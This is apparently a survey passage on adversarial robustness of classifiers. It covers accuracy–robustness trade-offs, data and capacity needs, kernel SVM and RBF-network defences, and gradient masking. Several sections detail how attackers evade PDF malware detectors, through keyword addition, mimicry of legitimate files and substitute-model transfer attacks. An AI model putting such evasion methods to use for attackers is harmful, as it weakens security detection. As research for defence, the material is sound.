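Following the classes too closely can make a classifier less robust. Suppose one class is slightly more probable inside a pocket of width h, surrounded by the other class, and the class probability changes by at most about h^β over a distance h, for some β up to 1. If a classifier includes the pocket, an adversary who can move inputs by up to ε can change the classification of inputs within ε of the pocket's edges. A classifier that ignores the pocket misclassifies an extra fraction of about h^(β+1)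 of clean inputs. Ignoring the pocket is therefore better when h is smaller than about ε^(1/(β+1)). With β = 1 and ε = 0.01, it is better to ignore pockets up to about 0.1 wide, or ten times ε, leaving constants aside.

With n training examples and the same smoothness β in every direction, the best achievable difference in the worst case is of order

n^(−β(1+α)/(2β+d)) + ε^(β(1+α)/(β+1)) when αβ < 1.

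Here α describes how rare ambiguous inputs are. The share of inputs whose class probability is within t of one half must be at most a constant times t^α. The first term shrinks with more data, but the second remains even if the distribution is known exactly, and is roughly proportional to ε when αβ is 1 or more. The theorem assumes Euclidean attacks on inputs that fill a unit cube with a density bounded above and below. It also requires αβ ≤ d and α·min(1, β) ≤ 1. If smoothness differs between directions, the least smooth direction determines the second term.

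Zhang and colleagues prove that, for β ≤ 1 and αβ < 1, there is a range of budgets for which no classifier can achieve the best rates for both clean and robust error across the whole family of distributions. In their example, with d = 1, β = 1, α = 1/2 and a budget of n^(−1/2), achieving the best clean rate raises the excess robust error by a factor of order n^(1/24), which is only about 1.8 for a million examples, ignoring constants. The theorem doesn't cover Morris and colleagues' assumption of a steady crossing between the classes, which corresponds roughly to α = β = 1.

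Zhang and colleagues also built a classifier that fits local polynomials and uses attacks on held-out data to choose how much to smooth. They tested it on 569 breast tumours, each described by three rescaled measurements, with attack budgets from 0 to 0.08. Its average error was 6.35 per cent, compared with 6.79 and 7.01 per cent for two neural networks trained to resist attack. This suggests that a flexible classifier can do well without being a neural network, although the test used only three features and an image has thousands.

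### How much data does robustness need?

Learning a boundary that can take any shape may require an enormous number of examples. In the finite-data version of Morris and colleagues' theorem, the number that guarantees a boundary close to the Bayes boundary grows like ε^(−3d/2) if the boundary has corners, and slightly faster than ε^(−2d) for the tighter guarantee with a smooth one. With 784 pixels (d) and a budget (ε) of 0.1, ε^(−3d/2) is 10^1176. These numbers of examples are sufficient, but a learning algorithm that exploits some structure in the data may need far fewer.

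Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, found a large gap between clean and robust learning even on a simple task. The two classes are centred on θ and −θ, where θ has length √d, and each feature has independent normal noise with a standard deviation of at most a constant times d^(1/4). A linear classifier with weights yx, learned from a single labelled example (x, y), has a clean error of at most 1 per cent with high probability.

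Robustness requires more examples because noise in the weights lets an attacker lower the score further. The average score for the correct label is about d. An ℓ∞ attacker can lower it by ε‖w‖₁, which is about 0.8εσd when the weights come from one noisy example. Averaging yx over n examples divides the noise by √n, so the attack stops working once n exceeds roughly ε²σ². At the highest noise level, this threshold is proportional to ε²√d.

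Schmidt and colleagues' theorems make this precise. For budgets between ¼d^(−1/4) and ¼, a linear classifier reaches a robust error of at most 1 per cent with high probability if n ≥ c₂ε²√d. No learning algorithm of any kind can do much better. If the coordinates of θ are independent standard normal values, σ = c₁d^(1/4) and

n ≤ c₃ε²√d / log d,

the expected robust error is at least (1 − 1/d)/2, which is almost as bad as guessing. Here c₁, c₂ and c₃ are fixed constants. An accurate and robust classifier exists in this task and is linear, so the shortage of data is the whole problem, unlike in Tsipras and colleagues' task.

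In a second task, a non-linear step removes the extra cost. Every feature is 1 or −1 and matches a class pattern with probability ½ + τ, where τ is at least a constant times d^(−1/4). One example is again enough for a clean error of 1 per cent. For linear classifiers with τ = c₁d^(−1/4) and a budget below 3τ, the expected robust error is at least ½ − γ whenever

n ≤ c₂ε²γ²d / log(d/γ),

for any γ between 0 and ½. With a budget of the same order as τ, the required number of examples again grows like √d, apart from the logarithm. At budgets above 3τ, no linear classifier achieves a small robust error, however much data it has. But if the classifier first rounds each feature to 1 or −1, the step that the last section described as undoing the attack, one example is enough for a robust error of at most 1 per cent at any budget below 1.

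MNIST digits are nearly black and white, so Schmidt and colleagues tried a similar step on them. They replaced a network's first layer with two fixed filters, max(0, x − ε) and max(0, x − (1 − ε)). Both filters still output zero when an attacker brightens a black pixel by up to ε, so the protection for those pixels doesn't come from gradient masking. The filters greatly reduced the number of training examples needed for robustness, and at ε = 0.1 even ordinary training came close to the best robust accuracy then known. On CIFAR-10, whose pixels take many intermediate values, the filters made no significant difference.

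Adversarial training on CIFAR-10 generalised poorly, which suggests a lack of data. Schmidt and colleagues' network fitted the attacked training images almost perfectly but classified only 47 per cent of attacked test images correctly. Yang and colleagues found the same pattern, with 93 per cent accuracy on attacked training images and 44 per cent on attacked test images. Both groups attacked with projected gradient descent, which can miss adversarial examples, so the true robust accuracies could be lower.

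Yang and colleagues reduced the gap with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training to limit overfitting. When they added it to TRADES, a variant of adversarial training that penalises differences between the outputs for clean and attacked inputs, robust test accuracy rose from 48.6 to 52.3 per cent and clean accuracy barely changed. They conclude that the trade-off comes from current training methods. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) also argues that the difficulty lies in learning robust classifiers that generalise, and stresses the amount of training data.

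### Does robustness need a larger model?

A boundary that only has to separate the training points can be simpler than one that also has to separate the regions within which an attacker can move them. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Madry et al., 2017) illustrates this with points that a straight line separates. Under an ℓ∞ limit, the attacker can move each point anywhere within a square around it. The line cuts through some of these squares, and a boundary that avoids them all has to be much more complicated.

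In their experiments, larger networks were more robust even without adversarial training, and the loss under attack fell as capacity increased. Small networks trained against projected gradient descent learned nothing useful, like the linear classifier in an earlier section when adversarial training set all its weights to zero.

Nakkiran uses the same idea to offer another explanation of the trade-off. Accuracy and robustness may conflict because the available classifiers are too simple, even if the task allows both. In one of his examples, a linear classifier's robust error must approach 100 per cent as its clean error approaches zero, but a more complex classifier can make both small. In Tsipras and colleagues' task, by contrast, added complexity can't help.

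The experimental evidence on capacity is mixed. *Towards Understanding Adversarial Examples Systematically* (2019) found that widening a network's layers made it more resistant to gradient-based attacks. The improvement disappeared under the Carlini and Wagner attack, which searches for a small perturbation by optimisation. Some apparent benefits of capacity may therefore arise only because the tests used weak attacks. In a linear model with extra features, Vilucchio and colleagues found that the effect of adding parameters depended on how they measured robustness and how many parameters the model already had.

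### Gradient descent can miss a robust boundary

A network with enough capacity for a robust boundary won't necessarily learn one. *How benign is benign overfitting?* (2020) trained three networks on an artificial two-class task: one with two layers of 100 units, one with two layers of 1,000 units, and one with four layers of 100 units. All three learned boundaries much simpler than robustness required, and the nearest-neighbour rule was much more robust on the same data.

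A calculation with unrelated examples shows how this can happen. If 100 training inputs, each of length 100, are at right angles to one another in a space with 10,000 features, any two are about 141 apart, so a boundary halfway between them would be about 71 from each. The linear classifier with the widest margin adds up all the examples, with a plus sign for one class and a minus sign for the other, and its boundary is only 10 from each example. An attacker can flip an input's label by moving the input along this sum. This changes its overlap with each example by only 1 per cent, but the 100 small changes add up.

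A network of rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged, can avoid this. It could have one unit per example, each active only when the input overlaps that example by more than half. An attacker would then need a perturbation of at least 50.

Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022), in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, prove that gradient descent can produce a non-robust network even though robust networks exist for the same data. Their theorem concerns ReLU networks with one hidden layer, trained in the limit of very small steps on inputs that are nearly at right angles to one another. Training drives each hidden unit's weights towards a signed combination of training examples. Moving an input along the signed sum of all the examples therefore pushes every unit that favours one class up and every unit that favours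 the other down. The bias towards wide margins, which often helps clean accuracy, produces this weakness. The margin is measured relative to the size of the network's weights, so a wide margin doesn't ensure that inputs are far from the decision boundary.

*The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (Frei et al., 2023) extended the result to data that form clusters whose centres are only weakly correlated. Under the paper's assumptions, gradient descent finds a ReLU network with one hidden layer that classifies new inputs accurately but is vulnerable to small ℓ2 attacks, even though a robust network of the same kind exists.

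A different activation function, which each unit applies to its weighted sum, may change this outcome. Min and Vidal (2024), in *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?*, studied similar clusters with units that raise the ReLU's output to a power. They proved that a particular classifier built from such units is robust, and they analysed how the units align with the data early in training. They conjecture that gradient descent goes on to reach this classifier, and their experiments support this. The example with 100 inputs suggests why such units could help. An attack that creates 100 overlaps of 0.01 produces a total of 1 with ordinary ReLUs, but only 0.01 if their outputs are squared.

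## Do kernel machines resist attack in security tasks?

Kernel machines offer some resistance, but less than early tests suggested. On malicious PDF files, an SVM with an RBF kernel withstood more changes than a linear SVM, but attackers could still evade it. Some of the apparent resistance of narrow kernels comes from gradients that point the attack in the wrong direction, not from a more distant boundary. RBF kernels can also enclose the legitimate class, so attackers have to make malware resemble legitimate files. How much this helps depends on how closely they can do so and how many false alarms users will accept.

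### How an RBF SVM labels empty space

When an RBF SVM detects malware, similarity to a stored malicious file raises the score and similarity to a stored legitimate file lowers it:

f(x) = Σ αᵢyᵢ exp(−γ‖x − xᵢ‖²) + b.

Here yᵢ is 1 for malicious files and −1 for legitimate ones, αᵢ is a positive weight, and a positive score means "malicious". Far from all the stored examples, the exponentials are close to zero and the score is approximately b, so the sign of b determines the label.

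Suppose there is one feature, with a malicious example at 0 and a legitimate one at 3, both with a weight of 1, and γ = 1. If b is 0, the boundary is at 1.5, between the two classes. If b is −0.1, the boundary encloses the malicious class, and the detector flags only inputs between about −1.52 and 1.34. Malware at 0 can then escape in either direction, and if it moves left, it escapes without resembling anything legitimate. If b is 0.1, the boundary encloses the legitimate class, and the detector accepts only inputs between about 1.66 and 4.52, so malware has to move towards the legitimate class to escape.

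The kernel width determines how far a point must be from the data before its score depends mainly on the bias term b. A larger γ makes the kernel narrower. With a wide kernel, the score changes gradually and the boundary is often nearly flat across the data.

Error penalties matter because they cap the weights αᵢ. Russu's doctoral thesis, *Secure Machine Learning against Evasion and Poisoning Attacks* (2017), gives examples in which an SVM encloses the legitimate data more closely when the two classes have different error penalties or different values of γ. The effect of unequal penalties is hard to predict, because the total weights of the two classes must be equal and developers may adjust b afterwards to reach a chosen false-alarm rate.

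### The hope for non-linear detectors

Early research on evasion focused on linear classifiers and, later, on classifiers in which one class fills a convex region. *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (2014) notes that this left out most of the interesting non-linear classifiers, including kernel SVMs and neural networks.

A 2013 test by Šrndić and Laskov seemed to confirm the hope that kernel machines would be safer. They attacked their own PDF malware detector, an SVM with an RBF kernel, and their most aggressive strategy succeeded for only 0.025 per cent of malicious files. They had no rigorous explanation, but suspected that the kernel hid the important features behind a transformation that was hard to invert.

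Biggio and Roli reject this explanation. The attack suited linear classifiers and was too simple for a non-linear one, so its failure gave no information about stronger attacks. An attacker also doesn't need to invert the transformation. The slope of the score at the current input is enough, and for an RBF SVM it is

∇f(x) = −2γ Σ αᵢyᵢ exp(−γ‖x − xᵢ‖²)(x − xᵢ).

Moving against this gradient takes the input away from nearby malicious examples and towards nearby legitimate ones. Biggio, Corona and colleagues built an attack on this principle in *Evasion Attacks against Machine Learning at Test Time* (2017), first presented in 2013. The attack lowers the score as far as the limit on changes allows, instead of stopping just past the boundary, where slightly adjusting the threshold would catch the file again. Šrndić and Laskov later used the same attack and found that non-linear PDF detectors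 were vulnerable after all.

### The test on malicious PDF files

Biggio and colleagues used 500 malicious PDF files from a public collection and 500 legitimate ones from the web. They represented each file by its counts of about 100 keywords, which indicate the types of object inside it. The attacker could add up to 50 keywords per file but could not remove any, because adding objects to a PDF is easy and removing them can corrupt it. The researchers set each detector to flag 0.5 per cent of legitimate files and measured how much malware it missed.

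The attack kept adding the keyword with the most favourable weight, usually /Linearized. After 5 to 10 additions, the linear SVM missed almost all the malware, however heavily training penalised errors. The RBF SVM resisted the same attack better, and neural networks with one hidden layer seemed much more robust than either SVM.

The neural networks' advantage came largely from gradient masking. For many files, the attack stopped after a few steps or never started. Biggio and colleagues had anticipated this problem and also tested a version of the attack that minimises

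f(x) − (λ/n) Σ K((x − xᵢ)/h).

The sum runs over n legitimate files, K is a similarity measure that decreases with distance, h sets how quickly it decreases, and λ sets the weight the attacker gives the sum. This mimicry term moves the attack towards legitimate files even where the detector's score has no useful slope.

Adding mimicry helped the attack evade the RBF SVM with γ = 1 significantly more often, and it helped even more against neural networks. Mimicry made the attack less successful against the linear SVM, because the plain gradient already gave the best direction. An attack that is ideal for a linear detector can therefore make a non-linear one look safer than it is. *Towards Adversarial Malware Detection* (2018), a survey of PDF attacks, credits this work with the first evidence that attackers can evade non-linear malware detectors.

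The attacks worked even without access to the trained detector. Biggio and colleagues trained substitute detectors on only 100 files labelled by the target detector. Without mimicry, attacks built on these substitutes succeeded only slightly less often than attacks with full knowledge of the target.

The exact detection rates are less certain than the overall pattern. Each test set had 500 files, about half of them legitimate, so a false-alarm rate of 0.5 per cent allows roughly one false alarm. One or two unusual legitimate files could therefore move the threshold, although averaging over five random splits reduces this effect.

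### Does a narrower kernel move the boundary away?

Han and Rubinstein (2017), in *Adequacy of the Gradient-Descent Method for Classifier Evasion Attacks*, tested how kernel width affects a gradient attack. They used two sets of handwritten digits, MNIST and USPS, and the Spambase collection of emails. The attacker could change every feature and had 30 steps to get the input mislabelled. Their linear SVMs, tested on MNIST, failed every time, but narrow RBF kernels stopped most attacks:

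| Attack | Success with a wider kernel | Success with a narrower kernel | Clean accuracy, wider and narrower |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST: 3 mislabelled as 4 | 100% (γ = 0.01) | 5.3% (γ = 0.5) | 99.5%, 99.8% |
| USPS: 6 mislabelled as 7 | 92.9% (γ = 0.01) | 8.2% (γ = 0.06) | 99.7%, 99.7% |
| Spambase: spam mislabelled as legitimate | 41.8% (γ = 0.2) | 13.3% (γ = 100) | 91.3%, 91.4% |

The attacker's success rate often fell abruptly as γ increased. When the attacker tried to turn a 1 into a 2, it fell from 90.1 per cent at γ = 0.1 to 36.3 per cent at γ = 0.125. Han and Rubinstein conclude that a carefully chosen, less smooth kernel can resist gradient attacks without losing accuracy.

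An attack can fail even when the boundary hasn't moved. In the earlier example with a malicious point at 0, a legitimate point at 3 and b = 0, the boundary stays at 1.5 for every γ. Suppose an attacker starts at −0.5, which is 2 from the boundary. When γ is 0.05, the legitimate example has the larger effect on the attack's direction, so the attack moves right, towards the boundary. When γ is 1, the legitimate example is too far away to have a noticeable effect. The attack moves left, away from the malicious example, and fails because the score falls towards zero without ever reaching it. An attacker who computed the direction with γ = 0.05 would cross the boundary of either classifier.

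Han and Rubinstein's experiments show the same effect on real data. To classify an image as one of the ten MNIST digits, an RBF SVM gives each digit a score and picks the digit with the highest. Ordinary gradient descent lowers the highest score, f₁, but may also lower the second highest, f₂, so that their order never changes. The researchers therefore tried an attack that lowers the ratio f₁/f₂ instead, which pushes f₁ down and f₂ up if both scores are positive.

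At γ = 0.5, the new attack raised the success rate from about 24 to 100 per cent. The average ℓ1 change was about 18, equivalent to turning 18 of the 784 pixels from black to white. The same attack on linear SVMs needed slightly more, between 19 and 21. A narrow kernel that can be fooled by changes of this size has no clear advantage over a linear classifier, although neither figure is the true distance to the boundary. The new attack also succeeded every time at all the other values of γ tested, from 0.01 to 10. In this task, ordinary gradient descent had a low success rate because it followed a misleading direction.

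The evidence from the other tasks is less complete. On USPS, the ratio attack raised the success rate from 38.2 to 71.2 per cent. The second score was always negative, so lowering the ratio raises both scores, even though f₁ needs to fall. The remaining failures may therefore come from the attack or from a more distant decision boundary.

With two classes, one score is the negative of the other, so their ratio is constant and its gradient is zero. The two-class classifiers in the table, including those for spam, were therefore not tested against this stronger attack. The PDF experiment suggests that they should be tested against a stronger attack, since mimicry found evasions there that the plain gradient missed.

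Hiding the trained model doesn't prevent attacks. Han and Rubinstein trained five RBF SVMs on separate parts of MNIST, and attacks built using one model succeeded against the others between 65 and 72 per cent of the time.

### Why another study recommends a wider kernel

Russu gives the opposite advice. A smaller γ makes the score smoother, so the same change to an input should lower the score less. He supports this with an upper bound on the drop in score:

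f(x) − f(x + δ) ≤ Σ aᵢk(x, xᵢ)(1 − exp(−γ‖δ‖ₚᵖ)),

where aᵢ = αᵢyᵢ, and p is 2 for the RBF kernel and 1 for the Laplacian kernel, exp(−γ‖x − xᵢ‖₁).

The bound does not hold in general. Its derivation multiplies an inequality by each weight aᵢ, but the weights of legitimate examples are negative, which reverses the inequality. In the two-point example with γ = 1, the drop should be less than 1 according to the bound, but moving an input from 0 to 3 lowers the score by almost 2. The bound leaves out the drop caused by moving towards legitimate files, which is the only way to evade a detector that encloses those files.

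A valid bound uses the length ‖w‖ of the SVM's weight vector in the kernel's derived feature space. For the RBF kernel,

|f(x + δ) − f(x)| ≤ ‖w‖ √(2 − 2exp(−γ‖δ‖²)).

For the malicious example at 0, this guarantees that no change shorter than 1.38 can reach the boundary when γ is 0.05. When γ is 1, the guarantee covers only changes shorter than 0.54. The true distance is 1.5 in both cases, so the two kernels are equally robust here, although robustness is easier to prove with the wider one and a gradient attack is more likely to fail against the narrower one. On real data, γ usually changes the boundary as well. The image experiments in an earlier section found greater distances for a narrower RBF kernel, but the attack they used might have missed closer boundary points. So neither recommendation is safe as a general rule.

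### Hardened kernel machines

The penalties that harden linear SVMs don't carry over easily to kernel machines. The same link between penalties and perturbations holds in the kernel's feature space, but attackers change the original input. Altering a single input feature can change an input's similarity to almost every stored example, so an attack that is sparse in the input is spread out in the feature space.

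Russu therefore focuses on the choice of kernel. He recommends the Laplacian kernel against attackers who change a few features strongly, and the RBF kernel against those who change many features slightly. This advice resembles the matching rule for linear penalties, but it rests on the faulty bound, so it needs experimental support.

His experiment used 5,000 PDF files containing JavaScript for training and 5,000 for testing, and kept 100 features that were more common in malware. At a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, he compared an ordinary Laplacian SVM with one with unequal error costs and one with a different γ for each class. Both variants detected more malware under attack than the ordinary version, and unequal costs worked better than unequal γ values. The comparison didn't include a linear or RBF SVM, so it supports the adjustments but gives no evidence that a Laplacian kernel is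 the right choice.

Other methods model the adversary during training. Some treat learning as a game in which the attacker and the classifier repeatedly respond to each other. Russu objects that simulating attacks during training takes much more time and memory, and that the mathematical conditions for a unique solution can exclude realistic attacks. One such method requires the attacker's objective to be twice differentiable, which rules out attacks whose size is measured by ℓ1 distance. Biggio and Roli add that real attackers may not have the aims the game assumes.

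### Enclosing the legitimate class

Biggio and colleagues suggest penalising a classifier for labelling empty regions of the feature space as legitimate, to stop attacks from evading detection there. Malware would then have to imitate legitimate files, which may be impossible if it also has to keep a working exploit.

Russu tested a related detector that combines a random forest (a collection of decision trees) with a one-class SVM, which learns only from legitimate files and flags anything unlike them. A second one-class SVM combines their outputs. He used 17,826 PDF files with JavaScript and 6,776 Flash files, and simulated an attacker who added program calls taken from legitimate files. The forest alone was considerably vulnerable to this attack. The combined detector was much more secure and performed about as well as the best forest on unaltered files.

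However, the attack was not adapted to the combined detector. It added the contents of whole legitimate files, up to 50 of them in the JavaScript test, without checking whether the one-class SVM would still classify the result as normal. Adding so many calls can itself make a file unusual. A harder test would be an attack that makes fewer additions, chosen to lower the combined score.

Enclosure also can't stop an input whose features match those of the other class. If an attacker can only add keywords, a malicious PDF can be made to match a legitimate one only if the legitimate file has at least as many of every keyword. Keeping features that are more common in malware, as Russu did, makes this harder. But the attacker doesn't need an exact match, because any position inside the enclosure is enough.

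Biggio and Roli tested SVMs in a vision system for the iCub robot, where a deep network turns each image into a list of features and an SVM uses them to recognise 28 objects. They compared ordinary linear and RBF SVMs with a version that rejects inputs far from the training data. Rejection helped only against small perturbations. With larger ones, the network gave an image of a laundry detergent features indistinguishable from those of a cup, although the image still looked nothing like a cup. Biggio and Roli conclude that fixing this requires retraining or redesigning the deeper layers of the network.

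Tighter enclosure also rejects more legitimate inputs. On the robot's images, rejection added some errors even without an attack. In Russu's tests of linear SVMs, weighting the two kinds of error unequally improved security only slightly once he held false alarms at 1 per cent. Even that rate would block 1,000 legitimate PDFs a day at an organisation that receives 100,000. The 0.2 per cent rate used in the JavaScript test of the combined detector would block 200.

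## Do networks built from strongly non-linear units resist attack?

Networks of strongly non-linear units have resisted simple attacks very well, but often because the attacks failed for technical reasons. Some of these networks lost most of their resistance when other researchers attacked them with methods suited to the design. Several designs, including the deep radial basis networks described below, have not yet had such a test, so their robustness is unknown.

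### A unit that responds only nearby

A linear unit computes w·x + b, which keeps growing as the input moves in the direction of w. An RBF unit computes

p(y = 1 | x) = exp(−(x − μ)ᵀB(x − μ)),

where μ is the centre and the matrix B sets how fast the response fades in each direction. (Goodfellow and colleagues print the formula without the minus sign, so their matrix has to be negative definite for the response to fade.)

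With one feature, a logistic unit with a weight of 4 gives the positive class a probability of 98 per cent at x = 1 and practically 100 per cent from x = 3 onwards. An RBF unit centred at 1, with B = 1, gives 100 per cent at x = 1, 37 per cent at x = 2 and 2 per cent at x = 3. The logistic unit's confidence is therefore highest far from any training data, where the RBF unit's is close to zero.

Goodfellow and colleagues tested three models on 10,000 images of random noise, counting an error whenever a model gave any digit a probability above 50 per cent. A softmax classifier made this error on 59.8 per cent of the images, a maxout network on 98.35 per cent, and a shallow RBF network on none.

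### Low confidence instead of correct answers

The fast gradient sign method, with a budget of 0.25 per pixel, raised the same RBF network's error rate to 55.4 per cent, compared with 99.9 per cent for the softmax classifier and 89.4 per cent for the maxout network. But the RBF network's confidence averaged only 1.2 per cent on the altered digits it got wrong, against 60.6 per cent on clean digits. The maxout network's confidence in its mistakes averaged 97.6 per cent. Goodfellow and colleagues call RBF networks "naturally immune" in the limited sense that they have low confidence when an attack succeeds.

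Low confidence helps only if the system can decline to answer. A post-sorting machine can pass an unreadable address to a person, but a system that must choose a label would still be wrong on 55.4 per cent of the altered digits.

The average confidences limit what a rejection rule could achieve. Suppose the system declines to classify a digit whenever its confidence is below 10 per cent. If its average confidence on mistakes is 1.2 per cent, at most 12 per cent of them can reach the threshold, so it would still mislabel at most 6.6 per cent of the altered digits. With an average confidence of 60.6 per cent on clean digits, it could also reject up to 44 per cent of those.

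This calculation covers only a single-step attack that wasn't designed to produce confident mistakes. An attacker who knew about the threshold would look for the change that brings a digit closest to the centre of another class. Goodfellow and colleagues report neither this kind of attack nor any multi-step attack on the RBF network.

They also failed to extend the idea to deep networks. An RBF unit responds to a pattern only near its centre, so it may miss the same digit shifted by a few pixels, and a useful network needs more layers to handle such changes. They tried several models with quadratic units, including deep RBF networks, but every model with enough quadratic inhibition to resist attack had a high error on its training data. These networks are hard to train partly because an RBF unit's output is almost flat far from its centre, so the gradients there are very small. Gradient attacks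 also rely on these gradients, so a network that is hard to train for this reason may also look hard to attack.

### Units that respond to the largest difference

De Alfaro (2018), in *Neural Networks with Structural Resistance to Adversarial Attacks*, found a way to train deep networks of a related unit, which he calls RBFI. It computes

exp(−maxᵢ (uᵢ(xᵢ − wᵢ))²),

where w is the centre and each uᵢ sets how much feature i matters. The unit responds only to the largest scaled difference from its centre, so small changes to many features can't add up inside it. Its output changes at most √(2/e)·max uᵢ times as fast as the input measured in ℓ∞, while for a ReLU unit the corresponding figure is ‖w‖₁, which usually grows with the number of features. (The paper prints the square of the RBFI value, but its figures for trained networks are consistent with the correct one.)

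Such a unit resembles an AND gate because its output is near 1 only if every important feature is close to the centre. De Alfaro also used OR units, which output 1 minus this value, and alternated layers of the two types.

De Alfaro trained the networks with pseudogradients, which replace the true slope of a function with one that is easier to learn from. The exponential e^(−z) has a slope of −e^(−z), which is only about −0.0001 at z = 9. He used −1/√(1 + z), which is −0.32 there. He also let the maximum pass some of the training signal to features that were close to the largest. On a network with mixed AND and OR units, pseudogradients raised accuracy on clean MNIST digits from 86.35 to 96.79 per cent.

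The main experiment compared networks with three hidden layers of 512 units, all trained without adversarial inputs. The attack could change each pixel by up to 0.3, and the table gives the percentage of digits each network labelled correctly.

| Network | Clean | Fast gradient sign | Ten-step gradient sign | Projected gradient descent | Random noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 98.62 | 1.98 | 0.06 | 67.40 | 79.36 |
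| Sigmoid | 96.88 | 0.71 | 0.11 | 38.78 | 56.57 |
| RBFI | 96.96 | 94.90 | 93.27 | 93.32 | 96.23 |

The ReLU row casts doubt on the whole test. Projected gradient descent is supposed to be the strongest of these attacks, but it left 67.40 per cent of digits correctly labelled, while ten gradient-sign steps left almost none. Projected gradient descent therefore failed to find adversarial inputs that existed for about two-thirds of the digits. De Alfaro suggests that it concentrates on the pixels with the largest gradients, while the sign methods move every pixel by the full amount. That may explain the result, but it also means the 93.32 per cent in the RBFI row is weak evidence of robustness.

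The gradient-sign attacks have a different problem with RBFI networks, because the gradient of a maximum points to a single pixel, while lowering the maximum may require changing many at once. Pseudogradients might guide an attack better because they spread the signal over several pixels, but the paper doesn't specify which kind the attacks used. De Alfaro remarks that random noise was a better adversary than the gradient-sign attacks, a pattern that Athalye and colleagues treat as a symptom of gradient masking. In the table, noise does less damage than those attacks, so his remark presumably concerns larger budgets.

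De Alfaro computed a limit of 43.72 on how fast the whole network's output can change, which is too high to show that the network resists the attacks in the test. Outputs lie between 0 and 1, so the correct class can lead by at most 1, and an attack might lower its output while raising another's. The limit therefore gives no guarantee against perturbations larger than about 0.011, far smaller than the 0.3 allowed in the test.

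MNIST pixels are nearly black or white, so a robust network is possible at this perturbation budget, and the RBFI network may be one. But de Alfaro does not report testing it on adversarial inputs transferred from other models, or with a systematic search that uses only the network's outputs. Either test could find adversarial inputs that gradient-based attacks miss. He leaves convolutional versions, which would be needed for most image tasks, to future work.

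### Deep features with a rejection threshold

Habib Zadeh, Hosseini and Sra (2018), in *Deep-RBF Networks Revisited*, put RBF units only in the last layer. This revives an old design, since the LeNet-5 digit recogniser of the 1990s also ended in RBF units. An ordinary convolutional network first turns the image into ten features f(x). For each class k, the last layer then computes a distance

d_k(x) = ‖A_kᵀf(x) + b_k‖,

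raised to the power p for an ℓp norm. The network picks the class with the smallest distance, or rejects the input if even that distance exceeds a threshold T.

Training minimises the distance to the correct class y plus a penalty for every wrong class that is too close:

d_y(x) + Σ over j ≠ y of max(0, λ − d_j(x)).

The penalty applies until the wrong class is at least λ away. Without this penalty, the network could place all the classes at the same point. The slope of this loss doesn't shrink with distance as an exponential's does, which avoids the training problem Goodfellow and colleagues had. Without rejection, the best version trained with this loss labelled 99.22 per cent of MNIST digits correctly, compared with 99.06 per cent for a similar convolutional network with a softmax output.

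Habib Zadeh and colleagues then set the threshold so that accuracy on clean digits fell to 98 or 95 per cent. At the 95 per cent setting, the network rejected about 4 per cent of digits that it would otherwise have got right. They also trained some versions on noisy images, which made the RBF network, but not the softmax network, harder to attack.

They used standard software to attack the first 100 test digits, trying to get each one classified as each of the nine other digits. The table shows how many of the nine attempts per digit succeeded on average.

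| Network | One-step gradient sign | Iterative gradient sign | Plain gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 1.80 | 1.03 | 0.66 |
| Softmax, trained with noise | 2.18 | 1.16 | 1.32 |
| RBF, 98% accuracy | 0.79 | 3.93 | 0.60 |
| RBF, 98% accuracy, trained with noise | 0.48 | 0.76 | 0.54 |
| RBF, 95% accuracy, trained with noise | 0.15 | 0.03 | 0.18 |

Habib Zadeh and colleagues conclude that RBF networks are much more resistant. But the iterative attack reached nearly four times as many targets on the RBF network trained without noise as on the undefended softmax network, although it needed larger changes. All three attacks were also weak, reaching only about one or two targets in nine on the softmax networks, for which a better attack usually exists.

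That better attack was L-BFGS, an optimisation method that searches for a small perturbation leading to a chosen class. Habib Zadeh and colleagues acknowledge that it often succeeded against the RBF networks too. With noise in training and the 98 per cent threshold, the average change per pixel (as a root mean square) was 0.116 for the RBF network and 0.075 for the softmax network. Without noise in training, it was 0.072 and 0.049. On this evidence, successful perturbations were about one and a half times as large with the RBF layer, which is useful but leaves the network far from immune.

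Even those distances may be too high. A stricter threshold shrinks the region where the network accepts an input, so the shortest successful perturbation can't get shorter. Yet the averages fell from 0.116 to 0.108 under the stricter threshold. Either L-BFGS missed shorter perturbations at the looser threshold, or it succeeded on different digits and targets.

The untargeted attacks also favoured the defence because they were designed only to lower the correct class's score. They often ended in empty regions where the network rejects every input, and Habib Zadeh and colleagues counted these attempts as failures. An adaptive attacker would minimise the distance to the nearest wrong class until it fell below T. The researchers tested no attack designed around the rejection rule and used only MNIST data.

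### Saturated networks

A sigmoid unit saturates when its input is so large or so negative that its output stays close to 1 or 0. Nayebi and Ganguli (2017), in *Biologically inspired protection of deep networks from adversarial attacks*, reasoned that small changes couldn't get through a network of saturated units. They based the idea on the dendrites of nerve cells, whose branches often switch on or off instead of adding up many weak signals.

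The training loss included a penalty for every unit outside its flat range. For a ReLU with input h the penalty is max(0, h), and for a sigmoid it is the slope σ(h)(1 − σ(h)). The penalty's weight starts at zero and grows during training, so that the network learns the task first.

On MNIST, a saturated sigmoid network kept an accuracy of 94.43 per cent under the fast gradient sign method with a perturbation budget of 0.25, while the ordinary version fell to zero. A saturated convolutional network kept 98.45 per cent, compared with 83.83 per cent after adversarial training with the same one-step attack.

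Nayebi and Ganguli also tried stronger attacks. In one case, they ran gradient descent for 30 million steps to make a network classify a 3 as a 7, and it never succeeded. They took this as further evidence of robustness. However, the attack as they describe it had no limit on how much the image could change, and Athalye and colleagues list failure without such a limit as a symptom of gradient masking.

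Brendel and Bethge (2017), in *Comment on "Biologically inspired protection of deep networks from adversarial attacks"*, replicated the networks and found why they appeared to resist attack. In the saturated sigmoid network, more than 98 per cent of the gradient's elements were exactly zero, and the rest were sixteen orders of magnitude smaller than in an ordinary network. For 97.9 per cent of the images, the whole gradient was zero, so the fast gradient sign method didn't change the image.

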